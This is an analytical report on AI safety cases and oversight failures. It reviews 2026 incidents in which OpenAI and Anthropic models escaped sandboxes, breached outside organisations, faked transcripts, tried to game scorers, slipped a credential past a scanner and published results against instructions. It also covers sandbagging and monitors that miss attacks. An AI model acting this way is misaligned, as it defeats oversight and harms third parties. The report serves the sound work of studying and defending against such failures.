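The last column shows the joint failure that the safety case is supposed to rule out. A quiet period no longer excludes it, because a capable system without effective oversight causes no harm as long as it doesn't try to. An empty log makes the joint failure slightly more likely than the quiet period alone did, because it means oversight has not been stopping attacks. Confidence in oversight returns to 50%, its level before the system started running.

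A blocked attempt is bad news about the system, but it is the only result in the table that distinguishes between all the explanations. Managers who consider an empty log the best outcome are likely to overestimate how well their oversight works.

Real logs are harder to interpret. An incapable system may make clumsy attempts that would have failed anyway, so a logged attempt does not prove that the system is capable. The company can check this by letting the blocked action run to completion in an isolated copy of the environment. The monitor may also stop one attempt and miss the next, so each entry counts as only one successful test of the monitor. If the monitor keeps the log, a broken monitor will produce an empty one, so the company also needs a separate record, such as network logs.

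### How a failed safeguard stays hidden

If either safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, one can fail without any visible effect. For example, a model may become capable of sabotage while a good monitor stops every attempt, or a monitor may stop working while the model is still too weak to cause the harm.

Of these two hidden failures, a broken monitor is harder to find. If a newly capable model attempts harm, the blocked attempts will appear in a working monitor's log. A broken monitor leaves no such trace while the model is incapable, so the company will probably discover the fault only by testing the monitor or installing a stronger model.

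Aviation has rules about this problem. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines a latent failure as one that is "not apparent to the flightcrew or maintenance personnel". Under *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a latent failure is "significant" if it would become hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other specific failures or events. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) reports that the FAA revised its certification standards to make catastrophes from latent failures less likely. Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* says the proposal focused particularly on cases where one latent failure plus one more failure is enough for a catastrophe, and would require manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such cases.

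A company that relies on "incapable or overseen" is in this position as soon as one of the claims becomes false. The danger grows with the time between checks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that a change in settings opens a hole in RobotCorp's containment, and the monitor misses 2% of attempts. After a year without a check, there is a 41% chance that containment has a hole. If the hole does not affect the monitor, an attempt has about a 0.8% chance of getting past both. Weekly checks would keep that chance at or below 0.02%, about 40 times lower. Either way, the year would probably pass without harm, and the company would see the same clean record.

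The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe how an AI model could create latent failures. A model that helps to maintain safety tools might loosen the scoring threshold of a safety test, or add an exception to what a system logs. The change does no harm at the time and the software passes its tests, but a more capable model exploits the weakness months or years later. The reviewers consider this scenario low to moderate in plausibility but becoming more likely. They point out that a logging system, by definition, cannot detect a gap in its own log. In their robotics example, a model sets force limits 5–10% above the validated range, and researchers mistake the difference for normal experimental variation. RobotCorp's physical controls could fail in the same way long before an accident tests them.

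People can also weaken oversight without help from a misaligned model. The reviewers expect teams to give a model more autonomy and check it less as its record of good work grows. But the record may be good because of the oversight. In the four-combination example, a company that turned off oversight after the quiet period would have a one in three chance of releasing a capable system that attempts harm whenever it can.

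### Which premise a failure refutes

This is an instance of what philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, because any prediction also depends on assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and other theories. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", as Duhem wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

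The argument for ruling out a joint failure partly avoids this problem. In the cases Duhem described, a prediction depends on several premises all being true, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is false. The safety case needs only one of its two claims to be true, so harm by the foreseen route shows that both are false. But we learn little from a period without harm, because either claim alone would be enough to explain it.

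Duhem's problem also arises within each claim. Oversight works only if every step works, from coverage to response, so an oversight failure shows only that at least one step failed. Similarly, if the capability claim turns out to be false, the fault could lie in the choice of proxy tasks, the quality of elicitation or the assumption that the model wasn't sandbagging.

Astronomers have faced the same choice about what to blame. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

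A developer that blames an accident on a misconfigured server is protecting its main claims in the same way. It may be right, but the explanation needs its own test, as the proposed eighth planet did. If a misconfigured server let the sabotage through, the monitor should catch the same sabotage once engineers correct the settings. Quine observed that people prefer revisions that disturb the fewest of their other beliefs. For a company, the least disturbing explanation is often also the cheapest to act on, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

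### Learning from failures with an unknown cause

Statisticians have a similar estimation problem with "masked" failure data, where investigators can narrow the cause down to a few components but not to one. Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo (2017), in *Reliability of components of coherent systems*, analyse 172 computer hard drives observed for four years. Nobody identified the cause of failure in 38% of them. Repairers in a hurry may replace every suspect part, which fixes the drive but destroys the evidence of which part failed. A company that changes the model, the monitor and the permissions all at once after an incident will have the same difficulty.

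*Reliability Estimation in Coherent Systems* (2018) illustrates masking with ten systems that each need two of their three components to work. Investigators know which component was responsible in four of the systems and have narrowed it down to two in the other six. They also don't know when some components failed, because a component may have broken earlier without stopping the system. Similarly, when one of two safeguards fails unnoticed and harm occurs only after the other fails, investigators may know when the second failed but only that the first failed earlier.

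With enough failures, statisticians can still estimate how reliable each component is. The simplest methods assume that every cause is equally likely to be masked. Suppose 100 harmful changes get past RobotCorp's oversight. Investigators trace 40 to slow responses and 20 to missed detections, but can't tell which of the two caused the other 40. Under the equal-masking assumption, they would divide those 40 in the same two-to-one ratio, attributing about 67 of the 100 failures to slow responses.

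This assumption is doubtful for AI oversight. A slow response leaves a timestamped alert and a missed detection leaves none, so missed detections are more likely to end up among the undecided cases. If all 40 undecided cases were missed detections, missed detections would account for 60 of the 100 failures, and RobotCorp would have spent its money on faster responses when it needed a better monitor. Rodrigues and colleagues use a method that allows the chance of masking to differ between causes. Any such method needs many failures, so a developer can apply it to blocked attempts and minor incidents but cannot wait for a hundred severe incidents.

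### Methods for locating a failure

Engineers who diagnose faults begin by listing the possible explanations. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) treats an explanation as a set of faults, which remains a candidate as long as it is logically consistent with a model of the system and with the observations. In the four-combination example, the quiet period ruled out one candidate, and the log could rule out more. To locate a failure, a company has to arrange for observations that would differ depending on which remaining candidate is true.

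The easiest way to show which component failed is to give each claim its own indicator. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) sets observable faults aside because observing a fault is enough to diagnose it. A company can make many oversight failures observable. The monitor can send a regular signal that it is running, and the coverage and response records described earlier can show whether it received each action and when staff opened its alerts. Repeated capability tests serve as the indicator for the capability claim. A single measure, such as the number of harmful incidents, combines capability and oversight failures, so it cannot show which occurred.

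Some faults have no visible effect until someone triggers them. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) describes two systems with two controls each, identical except that one responds half as strongly to the second control. An operator who never uses that control cannot tell the systems apart, however long they watch. The same problem arises with a monitor that nobody attacks, because it raises no alarm whether or not it works.

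A company can test how well its investigators diagnose failures by using seeded faults, which are known problems put into the system on purpose. Planted attacks, which companies use to measure a monitor's miss rate, are one kind. A company can also break a safeguard, for example by stopping alerts from reaching staff in a test environment, and then ask investigators who don't know what it did to find the fault. If they blame the monitor, their method is unreliable, and the company has learned this before it has to depend on them after a real accident.

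The most direct test of the two claims is to remove one safeguard. The company copies the agent and its tools into an isolated environment with fake data and simulated robots, tells the agent to cause the harm, and compares runs with and without oversight.

| Oversight off | Oversight on | What the trial supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No harm | The agent is capable, and oversight stopped it |
| Harm | Harm | Both claims are false |
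| No harm | No harm | The agent is incapable, and nothing has tested oversight |
| No harm | Harm | The runs differed by chance, or oversight itself contributed to the harm |

Trials of the complete configuration, like the one in which RobotCorp ordered its agent to sabotage the product, provide only the middle column. Adding the runs without oversight shows whether a safe outcome was due to the agent or the monitor. This result is reliable only if the agent tries its best, because a sandbagging agent would produce the third row. The company must never do the runs without oversight on the live system, where removing one safeguard may leave no others in place.

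After an incident, a company can replay it, changing one condition at a time. Running the recorded actions through a new monitor, as OpenAI did, does not show what the agent would have done after being blocked. To learn that, the company has to restart the agent from a saved state. A single rerun shows very little because the agent may behave differently each time, so the company has to compare many runs. If the agent causes the harm in 30 of 100 runs with a certain tool and in 2 of 100 without it, the tool clearly matters.

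Investigators also have to choose which component to test first. The review *Sequential testing problem* (2025) describes a strategy that minimizes the cost of testing when a system has failed because exactly one of its components did. Investigators divide the cost of testing each component by the probability that it is the cause, then test the components from the lowest result to the highest. They don't need to test the last one, because if all the others work, it must be the cause.

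Suppose RobotCorp knows that oversight missed a change, and there are three possible causes. There is a 50% chance that staff responded too slowly, which takes two hours to check. There is a 20% chance that the monitor never received the change, which takes four hours, and a 30% chance that it received the change but did not flag it, which takes 30 hours. Dividing the hours by the probability gives ratios of 4, 20 and 100. If investigators check the staff's response first and then whether the monitor received the change, they need four hours on average. If they check the monitor's detection first and then whether it received the change, they need about 33.

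This shortcut is dangerous after a joint failure, because a joint failure involves more than one fault. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* also assumes that no more than one type of fault occurs in each run. A team that stops as soon as it finds a slow response may miss a fault in the monitor until the next incident. The team can use the shortcut to find one broken link quickly, but it should then test the other links.

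### Recording defeaters in advance

After an accident, people can nearly always find an explanation that spares the claim they care about. This is harder if the developer wrote down beforehand what could go wrong and what the signs would be. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this in *Defeater Cards*, based on gaps they found in a survey of 46 papers. Each card covers one defeater and answers six questions about it: what, why, who, when, where and how. The answers include the claim it affects, the component involved, the events that could trigger it, how the developer will monitor it, and the risk that remains.

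One example is a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining data from radar, cameras and radio signals. The safety case was based on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining their data can amplify errors they share. The card identifies the part of the software where this happens and the conditions that trigger it, such as glare near the horizon. If a drone later misses an aircraft in such glare, investigators can check that part of the software first.

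RobotCorp could write a card for the doubt that its agent may hide sabotage better than the engineers did when they tested the monitor. The affected claim is that the monitor catches sabotaged changes, and the trigger is a new version of the model. The card should also state which observation would confirm the doubt, such as a human reviewer finding sabotage in a change that the monitor had passed. If that happens, RobotCorp cannot easily dismiss the finding as bad luck, because it has already written down that such a finding would confirm the doubt.

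Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look robust. They demonstrate the cards on two systems but leave user studies for later, so it is not yet known whether the cards help investigators find causes faster. The cards also cannot cover a route to harm that nobody thought of, but an accident that matches none of them is a strong hint that the developer's breakdown of the hazard was incomplete.

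### The failed component, its cause and who is responsible

Finding the component that failed does not explain why it failed. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) uses "fault" for a state in which a component lacks a property it should have, and "failure" for the event in which a system can no longer do its job. The "failure cause" is the part or the fault that led to that event. A monitor that cannot recognise a new kind of sabotage has a fault from the day the agent learns to write it, but the failure happens later, when a sabotaged change gets through.

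The fault has its own causes. Suppose the monitor failed to catch the change because RobotCorp had installed a new model without testing the monitor against it. If engineers only retrain the monitor on the change it missed, the next update could cause the same problem.

Some researchers have tried to measure how much each component contributes to a malfunction. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives a component that helps to explain the malfunction a degree of responsibility of

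1 / (1 + |Γ|),

where |Γ| is the smallest number of other components that one must also assume to be faulty to explain what happened. Harm by the foreseen route requires both a capable system and failed oversight, so neither is a sufficient explanation without the other. Treated as two components, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

This should not be read as half the blame, because either safeguard would have prevented the harm if it had held, so neither failure partly excuses the other. The measure also behaves oddly within oversight, where a gap in coverage, a missed detection or a slow response could each explain the failure alone, so each scores 1 until investigators find out which one occurred. The measure is useful for ranking explanations, but it does not show who should have acted differently.

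Responsibility depends on people's duties and on what they could have known. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case distinguish the person who sets the agent's task, the person who examines its output or alerts, and the person with authority to stop it. At RobotCorp, the reviewer who approved the sabotaged change was the last person who could have stopped it. But if the company gave that reviewer hundreds of changes to review a day, and a manager approved the new model without having the monitor tested, most of the responsibility lies with the manager and the company.

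The reviewers recommend that the organisation, not individual employees, be the author of a safety case, and that staff write it in a culture without blame. This also makes it easier to find out which safeguard is failing, because investigators need records of late responses and near misses, and employees who expect punishment have a reason to leave them out.

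## Which safeguards failed in the incidents of 2026?

The conditions in RobotCorp's fault tree also work as questions about real incidents. Was the system capable of the harm, and did it attempt it? Did containment hold, did monitoring cover the activity, did anyone notice, and did the response come in time? At least some of these questions can be answered for four incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In each, an AI system reached something outside its working environment that its developer had meant to keep off limits, but what happened next differed greatly.

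### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software weakness. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Many copies of both ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production workers in Hugging Face's dataset service, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

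OpenAI deliberately relaxed some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, according to its technical report on the incident, published in August. It switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber tasks in its products, and ran the agents without the instructions and automatic reviewer those products use. This is defensible, because a test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning were also off, which the test did not require, since a monitor that only raises alarms would not have changed the scores.

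Capability tests therefore create a common cause of failure, because they run a company's most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A developer who estimated the chance of each failure from ordinary use and multiplied the estimates would badly underestimate the risk during testing.

Containment had been failing for weeks before the break-in, and people at OpenAI had noticed several times.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What followed |
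|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team, at around that time | The activity continued |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a server that supplied software packages, and probed the internal network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it went down | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
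| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security tool | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive. The on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Detection and much of the diagnosis had worked, but the staff let the test continue. When the server went down a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. They closed the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July the agents reached the internet again by another route.

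The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face more than three days later, at 04:38 on 11 July (all times are UTC). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know during those days that its agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face caught the intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

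OpenAI's response on 19 July was also too slow. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. At about 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a store belonging to OpenAI. Since August, OpenAI has expected a decision within 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. A decision that fast would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had seen the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

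This was a joint failure by the definition used throughout this report. The agents were capable of the harm and attempted it, and OpenAI's oversight neither detected nor stopped the attack while it was happening. The harm was serious but probably well below the threshold for severe harm used in the review of Google DeepMind's case.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model.

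Measured propensity can depend greatly on the situation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked Hugging Face made up at most 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A test of agents working alone would have missed this behaviour.

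Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to look for a way out and find the other agents. Training had also encouraged this behaviour, because agents had earned rewards in some training tasks by cheating or by probing systems that were off limits. Such probing became more common during at least one run.

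The two investigations reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on tasks they already believed were impossible. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents' motive matters for detection because a monitor that looks for copied answers could easily miss an agent that is studying the scorer.

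Neither account attributes the attack to a wish to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents that considered altering their transcripts wanted to deceive the scorer, not the people at OpenAI. The agents made little effort to hide from people, yet nobody stopped them for days, which is further evidence against the premise in Google DeepMind's case that a model needs exceptional stealth to do severe harm.

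At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack declined after that, so a time limit or a crash, rather than a safeguard, may be partly responsible for the decline.

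The investigators had too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Having a model investigate itself has the same weakness as having it monitor itself.

### Whether the missing safeguards would have helped

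OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. In experiments after the incident, running the agents with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products could reduce their propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Checking this was not part of METR's task, but METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

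This is probably right, though OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary. It is less reassuring when a company runs so many agents. If a hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. Those seven might never have found each other, and the attack might not have happened. But the agents shared what they learned, so one that found working credentials could supply all the others.

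The result also cannot justify the test as OpenAI ran it. The result is evidence about the model with its product safeguards, as customers use it, but OpenAI had removed those safeguards for the test. Applying the evidence there would be the mistake of scope described earlier.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that went wrong in September. In Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company explains, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption was false, but the safety case also correctly assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

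The agent's task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post, using clues and a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the question came from a published benchmark and searched the stored copy for the answer, but didn't find it. It then began testing its network access. A proxy blocked its first attempt to contact a public chatbot, but a gap in OpenAI's network filtering allowed a later one. After the chatbot answered a trial question, the agent sent it 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to reach the wider web.

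The alert came within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, so detection was far better than in July. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The automatic stop failed, and the manual stop worked late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the delay in its headline as a failed kill switch, which is accurate only for the automatic stop.

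The safety case assumed only that monitoring would *detect* a successful escape, but the oversight claim also requires someone to stop it in time. Monitoring did detect the escape, yet the agent still had hours in which it could have done more harm. The harm was slight mainly because the agent was looking for help with a search question. A reviewer could have found this weakness before the run by asking what would happen after the alert.

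Alignment training had not prevented the attempt either. OpenAI says its reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour, and the company decided not to resume training that model. A penalty can make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it, so a company whose safety case relies on a model's low propensity to misbehave has to show how rare the behaviour has become.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for others. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the IT之家 report mentioned earlier. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second such halt in three months, and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again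 as AI develops.

Accounts differ on what prompted the wider pause. Condon notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI's incident report ties it to the escape of 20 September. If the escape was the reason, OpenAI paused the other work about five days after discovering that an assumption of the safety case was false. Guidelines OpenAI issued on 28 September call for a plan to pause every affected run when such a problem is discovered.

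### The long-running model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had tested it before giving a limited group of employees access, but the tests missed several kinds of misbehaviour.

In one case, the model was trying to improve a method for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which said to submit results to GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure was fairly harmless, but stopping the model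 could not undo it.

Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. An assessor watching them fail might have concluded both that they couldn't escape and that the sandbox was secure. The new model kept trying and exposed the weakness. When models give up early, a record of failed escapes can overstate both their incapacity and the strength of their containment. Tests of either claim should push the model to keep trying well past the point where it would normally stop.

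In a second case, a scanner failed because it checked one action at a time. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the scanner blocked it from using a credential. The model then got the credential past the scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. The scanner was examining the model's actions, but not these plain-text statements, which would have shown what the steps were for.

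Limited access and human attention worked better. OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour and paused the model, then restored limited access under the new monitor described earlier. It has not published how long it took to notice each event, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it responded.

In the replay test of the new monitor, OpenAI rated every miss as low severity, but one of its examples raises doubts about that rating. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. If OpenAI based the low rating on the outcome, it credited the safeguards for luck. What the command would have done had it succeeded is a better guide to how the model might behave next time.

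The company also reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier, but such a report is only as informative as the monitoring behind it. The statement may well be true of this model under its new monitor. However, it appeared on the same day OpenAI found evidence that its agents might have broken into Hugging Face, after weeks in which agents in other research work had been getting onto the internet.

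### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

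A test is misconfigured when its environment differs from what its designers believe. Here, the designers must have believed, in some form, that an attack launched in the test could not reach a real organisation. Any safety argument that relied on that belief could have been logical and still have failed, because the mistake was about the environment rather than the model.

These incidents therefore provide different evidence from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, which is evidence about their ability to escape. If the barrier was missing here, the breaches show that the models could attack real systems, but much less about whether they could have escaped a sound sandbox. The breaches are also ambiguous evidence about propensity. A cybersecurity test instructs a model to attack its targets, so a model was following instructions if it mistook a real organisation for part of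 the exercise, but not if it realised the target was real and carried on.

The remedy also differs, because better alignment training would not have corrected the configuration. Before each test, staff could have tried to contact an outside machine from inside the environment. This check takes minutes and does not depend on how capable the model is. The claim that an environment is isolated should have its own evidence, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case argued with their example of a badly configured sandbox.

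### What each claim would have predicted

An inability case would have claimed that the agents could not escape, or could not do damage if they did. All four incidents contradict that claim for the settings in which they occurred. A developer could have avoided relying on it in July, because ExploitGym was meant to measure the models' capabilities, and it makes little sense to assume a test's result when arguing that the test is safe.

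A safety case based on propensity would have implied few or no attempts. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that this might have been roughly right for models with product safeguards, but it was wrong for persistent agents working on impossible tasks and in contact with each other. The September agent had no contact with other agents and still tried, so a prediction that attempts would occur only in "unusual conditions like those of July" would also have failed.

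Under a containment case, the prediction would have been that nothing left the sandbox, whatever the models' capabilities or tendencies. Agents disproved this on 26 May and again in June, so OpenAI could have rejected the prediction before the break-in. A safety case whose main claim was containment should have lapsed on 26 May and stayed invalid until someone had tested the repaired system. OpenAI repaired the server in July but evidently did not find the remaining route before letting the agents back in.

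A case that relied on "contained or overseen" would have been more demanding. For the July test, the author would have had to name the monitor that would catch an escape and the person who would stop it. The reasoning monitors were off. A security tool was on, but staff had already received one of its alerts and let the test continue. Writing this down would have shown that the argument depended almost entirely on the sandbox. In September, monitoring gave the same kind of case real support, and the case failed at a later, less damaging point.

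### What depends on the companies' own accounts

Outside evidence is strongest for the middle of the Hugging Face incident. METR read the agents' reasoning and traced their messages for 7 to 13 July, and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. METR's remit formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The remit did not cover whether the safeguards were effective, how OpenAI investigated or how the behaviour arose in training. METR also could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says that no removals beyond those it noted were important to its conclusions.

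The account of which safeguards failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. It covers the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, the timing of the response on 19 July, and what product safeguards or the new monitoring would have achieved. Some parts are more credible than others. OpenAI has little reason to invent an embarrassing decision by its own staff, and Axios read the same report as showing that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Claims that the new monitoring would have caught the attack serve OpenAI's interests and need independent tests.

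OpenAI is the only source for the timings of the September escape and the state of the safety case. Outside accounts can differ from a company's, as in the government-website incidents. Condon reports that Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Outsiders could see the long-running model's public submission and the entries that cited it, but only OpenAI has described the rest. Anthropic is likewise the only source for its explanation that its tests were misconfigured.

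In July, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's own investigation covered the agents' reasoning and the effect of the benchmark, but not the training.

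The table compares the incidents. "Unclear" means that the accounts discussed here do not settle the question.

| Claim | Hugging Face, July | Training run, September | Long-running model | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is incapable of the harm | False | False for escape; its capacity for serious harm is unclear | False for escape; its capacity for serious harm is unclear | False for attacks on real systems; unclear for escape from a sound sandbox |
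| The system will not attempt it | False | False, despite a penalty in training | False | Unclear, since the tests called for attacks |
| Containment holds | Failed repeatedly from May | Failed | Failed | Failed through misconfiguration |
| Monitoring covers the activity | Failed for reasoning monitors; security tools were on | Held | Partly held; the scanner checked single actions | Unclear |
| Someone notices | Early signs noticed; OpenAI missed the attack itself, and Hugging Face caught it | Held, with an alert within 15 minutes | Held, but the timing is unclear | Unclear |
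| The response comes in time | Failed in June and on 19 July | Automatic stop failed; manual stop took about 2.5 hours | Too late for the public post; access paused afterwards | Too late to prevent the breaches; otherwise unclear |
| Main source | OpenAI, with METR and Hugging Face on the attack | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
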